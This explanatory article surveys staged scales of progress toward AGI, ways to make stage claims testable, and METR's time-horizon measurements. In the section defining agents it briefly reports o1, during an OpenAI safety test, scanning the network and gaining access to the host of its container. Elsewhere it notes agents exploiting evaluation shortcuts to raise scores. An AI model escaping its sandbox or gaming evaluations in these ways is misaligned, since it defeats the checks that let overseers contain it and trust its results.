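# Capability stages on the way to AGI: AI agents, AI that produces new ideas, and how to tell when each has been reached

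## The main staged scales and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people, which tasks and how much autonomy, so specialists disagree about how far off it is and whether it has arrived. Partly for that reason, AI developers and researchers describe progress toward AGI as a series of stages. In OpenAI's 2024 series, AI first holds conversations, then solves problems, acts on a user's behalf, contributes new ideas, and finally does the work of a whole organization.

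Most readers encounter these stages through claims that a system "is now an agent" or "is now an innovator", usually made by the company that built it and often without reference to a scale. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME in August 2026 that he expected the coming Astra model to be the company's first to invent new things in a meaningful way. In the same interview, Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, put the company about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae pointed out that this was an internal estimate and that no universal scale exists to check it against. A week later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left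 users to decide whether Astra qualified.

A staged scale should make such claims easier to discuss. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares its scale to the standard levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full self-driving) and gave regulators and carmakers a common vocabulary for policy and progress. The scale is meant to do the same for AI, so that people can compare models, assess risks, give policymakers clear criteria and tell how far a system is along the path to AGI.

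### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by having it guess each next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and adjusting it to improve its guesses. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most of modern AI development as drawing out abilities that this one process has already created. Developers do this by writing suitable instructions, training the model further on narrower material, or using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what worked.

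A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, called its "chain of thought", before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) explained that o1 could plan an approach and even explore several before answering, whereas earlier models such as GPT-4o began answering at once.

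An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, testers asked o1 to exploit a flaw in software running inside a container, a sealed-off compartment on a computer. When the container stopped running, o1 scanned the network, gained access to the system hosting the containers, and used that access to get the information it needed. At the time, Altman placed o1 only at the beginning of the problem-solving stage, one stage before agents.

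A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare different systems on the same work.

### OpenAI's five levels

According to the news site PYMNTS, OpenAI showed its five-level scale to employees on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, citing a company spokesperson. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* presented the levels as a way to track progress toward software that can outperform humans. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a few words on each level, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeated. The spokesperson said more about the levels than the document did.

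| Level | Name | OpenAI's document | Fuller description given to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The conversational systems available in 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
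| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can develop innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | No further detail |

The two descriptions of a level can set quite different standards. "Human-level problem-solving" sounds like a much larger claim than the longer version quoted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024), which covers only "basic" tasks and compares the system with an expert who lacks the tools experts normally use.

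At Level 3 the gap is in the other direction, because almost any model with a harness can take actions, but acting for several days is much harder. "Several days" could mean days on the clock or the amount of work a person would do in days. By the second meaning, OpenAI's own agents still fell short in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update estimates that in October they finished, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

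The wording of Level 4 matters most because helping someone invent is a different achievement from inventing. OpenAI's document uses the phrase "aid in invention", and the business site Quartz similarly describes AI that can help develop new inventions. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that innovators "can make new inventions". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* describes AI that aids the invention of new ideas and contributes to human knowledge, while McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* describes systems capable of new scientific discoveries. A literature-search tool that saves a chemist a month would meet OpenAI's description but not McKay's. The broadest fair reading is that the innovator stage begins when AI produces, or helps to produce, ideas new to human knowledge. Anyone who announces that a system has reached this stage should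 say whether it produced the ideas or helped someone produce them.

AGI is not on the list. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that are highly autonomous and do better than people at most jobs of economic value, and Goldman asked whether that meant Level 5, Level 4 or some unlisted Level 6. The answer mattered financially because, under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only the technology OpenAI developed before then. Goldman also noted that the company's self-assessment was convenient, since executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and on the cusp of Level 2, which made it look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. That is speculation about motive, but the reported definitions also gave outsiders no way to check the placement. *Misnaming and other issues*, a post on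 the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although the report presented them as steps to human-level AI.

OpenAI called the scale a work in progress. Quartz reported that the company's leaders could revise the levels after hearing from employees, investors and the board, and that it planned to share them with investors and others outside the company. Altman used the scale in public that September at a T-Mobile event. He said that o1 was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second, and that the most exciting thing about the second was that "it enables level three relatively quickly". According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, which covered the same talk, agents would then lead to systems that innovate. So Altman was treating the levels as a causal sequence as well as a list, and that stronger claim needs its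 own evidence.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a definitive version since, and its more recent milestones have other names. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Two months later Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to capability, with proof of safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. They suggested measuring those thresholds by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki's post, which argued for that measure, does not mention the five levels.

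The ideas behind the levels have lasted better than the numbering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that reasoning models can now operate computers and carry out research projects, and that they are "starting to push the boundaries of science". These abilities correspond to Levels 2, 3 and 4, but Pachocki names no test for any of them.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

The DeepMind scale is older than OpenAI's and much more detailed. Morris and seven colleagues wrote it in 2023 and published it in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. They began by criticizing nine existing definitions of AGI. The Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its writing from a human's, mostly shows how easy people are to fool. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether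 it could make $1 million within months, but this measures only profit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough if the system is often wrong.

Out of this review came six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so that neither consciousness nor human-like thinking is a requirement.
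2. Count both generality (how many kinds of task) and performance (how well).
3. Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones.
4. Count what a system demonstrably could do, without waiting for anyone to deploy it, since law or ethics may hold deployment back.
5. Test on realistic tasks that people value, even when those are harder to score automatically.
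6. Define a path with several levels instead of a single finish line.

The scale is a grid based on the second and sixth principles, with performance down the side and generality across the top. The examples are the paper's and date from September 2023.

| Performance | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
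| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
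| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

From Competent upward, the percentiles rank a system against adults who already have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The 50th percentile is therefore the median practitioner, who is much better than the average person at most specialized work.

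A system counts as Competent AGI only if it reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, however well it does on a few of them. Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging overall. They recommended that developers publish this breakdown by task alongside each model. A single rating also does not show the difference between what a system can do and what its users get from it. Morris and colleagues thought DALL-E 2 was Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts needed to get its best images.

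The grid is useful because it recasts several disputes about the word AGI as disagreements about which row matters. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing Emerging AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso AGI, and most of the older academic definitions correspond to Competent AGI.

Axios wrote in July 2024 that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's five levels mention AI acting without human direction. DeepMind's performance levels omit this by design, because Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, from a human doing everything to "AI as an Agent", which means full autonomy. They expected that top level to become workable only with Virtuoso AGI or beyond. "Agent" is therefore the middle level of OpenAI's scale but the top level of DeepMind's autonomy scale, so people may use the word for very different systems.

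### Kinds of activity and grades of performance

OpenAI's scale orders its levels by kind of activity: talking, solving problems, acting, inventing, and running an organization. DeepMind's scale rates systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. It has no separate level for any activity, so acting and inventing would be among the tasks used to test a system.

AlphaFold is easy to place on the DeepMind grid, as Superhuman and narrow, but hard to place on OpenAI's scale. It plainly aids discovery, which is Level 4, but it can't hold a conversation or carry out tasks for a user over several days. Either it skipped three levels or the scale is implicitly limited to general-purpose systems. A general agent that works for days but fails at half of what it attempts is easier to place on OpenAI's scale than on the DeepMind grid. The reported wording of Level 3 doesn't mention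 a success rate, so the developer could correctly call the system an agent. To place it on the DeepMind grid, someone would have to compare its results with those of skilled adults, task by task.

A single demonstration can also fit two of OpenAI's levels. Infobae reports that TIME watched 16 of OpenAI's AI agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem, work on the parts and assemble a possible proof. This way of working belongs to Level 3. Whether the result belongs to Level 4 depends on whether the proof is correct and new, which can't be determined by watching the agents work.

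Axios complained in 2024 that the companies might just be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another". That criticism is fair for OpenAI's scale but only partly fair for DeepMind's, since researchers can measure a percentile of skilled adults once the tasks are fixed. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, however, because they considered choosing the tasks too complex a job for one group. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and what share of the tasks a system must pass to count as general, though they guessed that the share would be very high and probably short of 100%. Ruling a system out is much easier on their account, because it only requires finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

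## Turning a stage name into a claim that can be tested

The name of a stage doesn't specify how to decide whether a system has reached it. Someone has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the share of tasks it must pass, and how often it must succeed at each one. They also have to set the harness and the budget, decide how much a person may help, and choose a judge. Until they do, two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the system is an agent.

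### How far the words stretch

"Agent" has no standard definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Another, from 2023, requires actions that consistently further a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behavior in advance.

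Developers also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model at each step and ends by booking a flight arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the script determines what happens next. Users are confused too. Shome and colleagues (2026), whom Lassiter and Bent cite, found that some people misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

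Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and coherence over time. They collect existing tests for each. A system can do well on some dimensions and badly on others, so a developer who calls a system an agent has to say which dimensions the claim covers.

The meaning of "agent" varies even more on the staged scales. OpenAI's wording covers anything from a single action to several days of work, while Morris and colleagues reserve the word for full autonomy, which they expect only from Virtuoso AGI or beyond. A system called an agent could therefore be a chatbot with a web browser or a machine that outperforms almost every specialist at most mental work.

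Almost any system can meet the weaker claim for an "innovator", that it helped with an invention. Testing that claim requires estimating what the system added, for example by asking whether the people involved would have reached the idea without it, and how much later. The stronger claim, that it made the invention, requires a record of who chose the problem, who had the idea and who recognized that it was right, plus a check that the idea is new to the field. DeepMind's autonomy table uses scientific discovery as the example for a level at which the AI drives the work and a person guides it. That level is just below "Agent", whereas OpenAI places "innovators" above "agents".

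### Which tasks, and compared with whom

The main reason to publish a task list before testing is that anyone who chooses tasks afterwards can pick the ones the system passed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, gives a definition the lowest mark for generality if the claimant can adjust the tasks when making the claim, however well the system performs. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) calls for much more to be fixed in advance: the tasks, their grouping into families of at least five, the scoring rules, the pass marks, the random settings, the accounting of costs, and even how far testers may alter a web page's layout to see whether the system copes. Chojecki fairly criticizes the existing ladders of levels as "descriptive, not operational", but the evidence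 for his own scale so far comes from synthetic experiments, not real systems.

Developers can train for a fixed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues prefer a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, which is harder to game but makes results harder to compare over time. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and that its makers designed to resist memorization, is an example. After systems beat the first version by using more computing power, the makers published a harder one. Aguilera Briones praises how openly they did this but still marks the test down for stability, because a score on one version does not translate into a score on the other. A claim can keep most of the benefits of both a fixed list and a living one if the developer names the version of the task list and an outside judge adds tasks that the developer has not seen.

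The tasks also have to resemble the work the stage's name suggests. Short questions with one right answer are easy to score, but scores on them are weak evidence of whether a system can run a project for two days.

"Better than a human" is vague in the same way, because it doesn't specify which human. The median adult, a well-educated adult, a specialist and the best person alive set very different standards. For a claim about agents, the natural comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job, because that is the choice an employer faces. A comparison with the general public is easier to arrange, but it overstates a system's ability at specialized work. For a claim about innovators, comparing the system's ideas with the field's recorded knowledge matters more than comparing the system with individuals, because an idea that would impress the median chemist may already have been published.

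Whoever designs the test must also decide which tools the people being compared with the AI can use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A regulator would learn little from comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Similarly, the realistic alternative to an AI agent in an office is now often a person with an AI assistant. Comparing AI with unaided people is still useful for tracking progress over many years, because that standard doesn't change as tools improve.

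### What share of the tasks

Suppose testers give a system 100 cognitive tasks. It performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on 70 of them, and reaches the 90th percentile on 40 of those. On the other 30 it does about as well as an unskilled person. To earn a level on DeepMind's scale, a system must perform at that level on "most" tasks. If "most" means more than half, this system is Competent but not Expert, because 40 is too few. If "most" means at least 80%, or even 71%, it is only Emerging.

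Morris and colleagues leave the share open and mention 90% only as an example of a rule someone might adopt. One argument for a lower share is that we call people generally intelligent even though no one is good at everything. The practical argument for a high share is that users of a general-purpose system can't easily tell in advance which tasks are among the 30 it does badly, and they will give it those tasks too.

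Counting tasks one by one can also hide a narrow system. Suppose the same 100 tasks consist of two large families of 30, say programming and mathematics, and eight small families of five. The system could reach its 70 by passing everything in the two large families and two of the small ones, which is only four families out of ten. Chojecki measures generality by the share of families in which the average score reaches a set mark, and by that measure this system would fail even the "more than half" rule. Counting by family is better for any claim that uses the word "general", although part of the argument is then about how the testers grouped the tasks.

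### Success rate, harness and budget

A system that does a task once may not do it again. If it succeeds on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer could honestly report that it "can do" the task based on the first figure. The measures that Lassiter and Bent collect include two that separate these cases. Testers repeat each task under altered conditions, such as a reworded instruction, and report either the average or the worst result for each task. Their compendium also includes measures of consistency, which must be read alongside a success rate because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

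The required success rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. An agent that issues refunds has to be right nearly every time, but a system that proposes mathematical proofs can be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be very useful if a computer can check each attempt. This is why the definition of the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks a system can complete, includes a success rate.

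If a system can retry a task, a claim about its ability must include the budget. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, so a developer with enough money can make a rare success nearly certain. This is fair if the claim gives the number of attempts and their cost. Kapoor and colleagues built a public leaderboard for agents in 2025 partly because, as Lassiter and Bent report, existing evaluations didn't account for differences in cost and seldom caught agents that exploited shortcuts to raise their scores.

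The harness can matter as much as the model. Adding tools, memory or access to outside information can greatly change what the same underlying model is able to do (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel). Testers who put every model in one common harness learn how the models compare. If they let each developer bring its best harness, they learn what is currently possible, and if they test the product as sold, they learn what a customer will get. Morris and colleagues do not clearly favor one approach, since they count undeployed potential but also want benchmarks to approximate performance in deployment rather than under ideal conditions. Testing with the best harness is right for a claim that a stage "has been reached" somewhere in the world, but not for a claim about a product.

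### How much a person may help

A result is hard to interpret without knowing what the people involved did, and several research groups have proposed scales for describing how people and AI share the work. Morris and colleagues grade the role of the AI, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the role of the user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation to grade how much the system does without direction from its "principal", the person or group it works for.

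| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; a person does everything | No such level | Nothing |
| 1 | Tool for minor subtasks | Operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent | One automated task |
| 2 | Consultant, when a person asks | Collaborator, who shares the work and can take over | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to step in |
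| 3 | Collaborator on equal terms | Consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert that drives the work, with human guidance | Approver, who clears obstacles and signs off on important actions | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Agent with full autonomy | Observer, who can only watch or switch it off | All tasks, without oversight |

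The same level number doesn't mean the same thing in each column. "Consultant" refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scale but to the human in Feng and colleagues'. Even at the top level, Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI will still consult people when appropriate, whereas the user of Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agent has no way to contribute. "Level 3 autonomy" is therefore as ambiguous as "agent" unless the writer names the scale.

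Feng and colleagues go furthest of the three in separating autonomy from ability. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while its developer chooses how autonomously it works. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At Level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. At Level 3, the agent plans and carries out the research but asks the user which areas to explore. At Level 5, it chooses the sources, data and analysis itself and delivers a finished report.

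Autonomy is therefore weak evidence of capability. A developer can make a very capable system ask permission before every step, or let a poor one run without approval. Feng and colleagues describe a program that runs all day without supervision but has access only to a calculator, so it has high autonomy and can do almost nothing. They also classify OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing product sold as an agent, at Level 2 because of how closely users work with it, not how capable it is.

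This argument has a limit, because Morris and colleagues expect greater capability to "unlock" higher autonomy. People will only successfully deploy and adopt, say, an AI collaborator once it is good enough. If customers leave a system alone for months and like the results, those results, rather than the autonomy, are some evidence that it works. Morris and colleagues also say that the right level of autonomy need not be the highest one a system could manage.

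A better approach is to measure how much help a system needs to reach a fixed standard. Feng and colleagues propose doing this with an "assisted evaluation". Testers choose a pass mark and first run the agent alone. If it fails, they run it again with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives feedback, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 55% alone, 60% with approvals and 85% with feedback is rated Level 3. With a pass mark of 90%, the same agent would be rated lower, so an autonomy level needs to be stated with the required success rate.

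Feng and colleagues define levels by how much human involvement the developer designed the agent to have, whereas this procedure measures how much it needs. An agent that cannot ask for help and succeeds 55% of the time is at Level 5 by design but fails the test at Level 5. A stage claim should report both how much help the agent is permitted and how much it needs. The help it needs is the relevant measure of whether it has reached a stage, while the help it is permitted matters most for risk. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses the five levels to set stricter controls for agents that act more freely.

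Simpler counts exist, but they can mislead. Lassiter and Bent list the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks on which a supervisor had to step in. If the supervisor misses problems, the rate will be low even when the agent performs badly. Chojecki counts the actions an agent takes without interruption, divides by a cap, limits the result to 1, and averages over the tasks. The formula doesn't include success, so with a cap of 50, an agent that clicks pointlessly 50 times and then fails gets full marks for that task. Chojecki also advises testers to report the share of tasks completed without intervention, which is much more useful.

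Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as only one of four properties. "Efficacy" is how much an agent can change its environment, weighted by whether that environment is a simulation, a setting where people carry out its suggestions, or the physical world. "Goal complexity" runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order. "Generality" runs from one task to the full range of human cognitive work. They rate four systems from 0 to 5 on each property.

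| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Go program and the tool-using language model get the same grade for autonomy but have little else in common. The car is the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than either language model. Ranking them by autonomy alone would therefore show very little about which was closer to AGI. The table is best read as an illustration, because the systems are old and the grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that researchers still have to work out how to measure these properties consistently. The four columns also don't include a success rate, so a claim based on them would still need one.

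### Who judges

Aguilera Briones groups existing definitions of AGI into five families, plus a sixth position that rejects any single definition, and scores an example of each on whether it could settle a public dispute. The criteria are whether people could turn the definition into an agreed test and whether it requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, names the standard of comparison, and keeps the same rule over time. Aguilera Briones then applies each definition to the invented but familiar-sounding claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

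| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Comparison | Stable | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with favorable tasks |
| Replacing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Position on a scale (DeepMind's levels) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only Emerging |
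| Matching an educated adult's whole range of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Nothing; rejects a single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to answer |

The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to today's systems, but it is still useful to see how much they vary on the same evidence. Much of the variation comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Someone who tests for better output on chosen tasks can find that a system beats such a person, but someone who requires the person's full range of abilities, including long-term memory, will conclude that it doesn't, because the system's abilities are uneven. The claim meets only the first standard, but it sounds impressive because its wording suggests the second, which is harder to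 meet.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. A high score means only that a definition is good for settling disputes. For instance, even if testers can administer them precisely, psychological tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in a machine.

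Alongside the scores, Aguilera Briones records who wrote each definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone outside can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows why this matters. At first, it left OpenAI to decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. They gave no reasons for the changes.

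A developer has some advantages in judging its own system: it has the newest models, the full logs and the people who know how to get the best out of the system. An outside judge may lack all of these and may depend on the developer for access. The sensible division is for the developer to run the system and for someone else to hold back some of the tasks, see every attempt and decide whether it passed. Feng and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for autonomy, in which an outside body would test an agent, certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, and require renewal when its tools or surroundings change. A certificate for a capability stage would need the same renewal rule, since a new harness can make it out of date within a week.

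### A form for stage claims

The entries below are invented. A developer could choose a stricter or looser standard for any row, but if the developer leaves a row blank, readers can fill it with whatever they already believe.

| To fill in | Example: agent | Example: innovator |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Completes office projects that take a skilled person two days | Solves open problems in one branch of mathematics, as opposed to helping someone solve them |
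| Tasks | 200 projects in 20 families; list published before testing, with a quarter of the projects held back by the judge | 60 unsolved problems chosen by specialists before testing |
| Comparison | Median professional in each line of work, with ordinary software and no AI | The published literature, plus specialists who have tried the same problems |
| Share required | The pass mark in at least 16 of the 20 families | At least 6 of the 60 problems |
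| Success rate | 9 runs out of 10 on each project | One correct solution per problem, with all failed attempts reported |
| Harness and budget | The product as sold; $100 and 48 hours per run | The developer's best harness; at most 500 attempts and $5,000 per problem |
| Human help | One set of instructions, then approval of payments only; every other intervention counts as a failure | People choose the problems and give no hints; full log published |
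| Judge | An outside laboratory that receives the same fee whatever the result | Two specialists with no ties to the developer, and a formal proof where possible |

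## Measuring how long a task a system can finish alone

For software work, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has already filled in most of the rows of that form. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do unaided. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This measure bears most directly on the agent stage because that stage is about extended tasks.

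The time horizon measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, not how long the AI system spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, warns against confusing the two and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, while another might run for three days without doing anything that would take a person more than an hour. The time horizon is therefore relevant to the "several days" of OpenAI's Level 3 only if the phrase means days of human work.

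### How METR calculates it

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has five steps.

1. Collect tasks. The suite that METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault, can be a long task.
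2. Time skilled people on them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
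3. Run the model repeatedly. METR chooses a harness and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task. Earlier rounds used about eight runs, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from eight to 16.
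5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%.

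For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite of 170 tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so in the formula β × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Since 289 is 3.42 doublings above 27, β is about 0.41, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

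These two numbers are enough to calculate the predicted success rate for a task of any length. For Opus 4.5 it is 71% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. A 24-hour task, or three working days, is 2.32 doublings above 289 minutes, which gives 28%. This last figure is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so nobody had measured Opus 4.5's success rate on a good sample of three-day tasks.

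The same arithmetic shows how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Opus 4.5's curve crosses 90% at about seven minutes and 99% at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a developer claims that its agent succeeds nine times out of ten on projects that take a person two working days, the claim implies a 50% horizon of about 685 hours, or 17 working weeks, assuming a slope like Opus 4.5's.

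A system with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same time horizon is therefore much more useful to people who know which tasks the system reliably completes, because they can delegate those fairly safely.

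### The results so far

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps a curve from taking an extreme shape when data are scarce. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so values from before and after it aren't directly comparable. The earlier values below come from METR's (2026) announcement of Time Horizon 1.1. The later values, except those in the last row, come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October.

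| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the correction** | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| **After the correction** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
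| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The 80% horizons are far shorter than the 50% horizons. Metavert lists 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, 66 for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. Claude Mythos Preview improved much more at 80% reliability, reaching about four hours on the version of METR's chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

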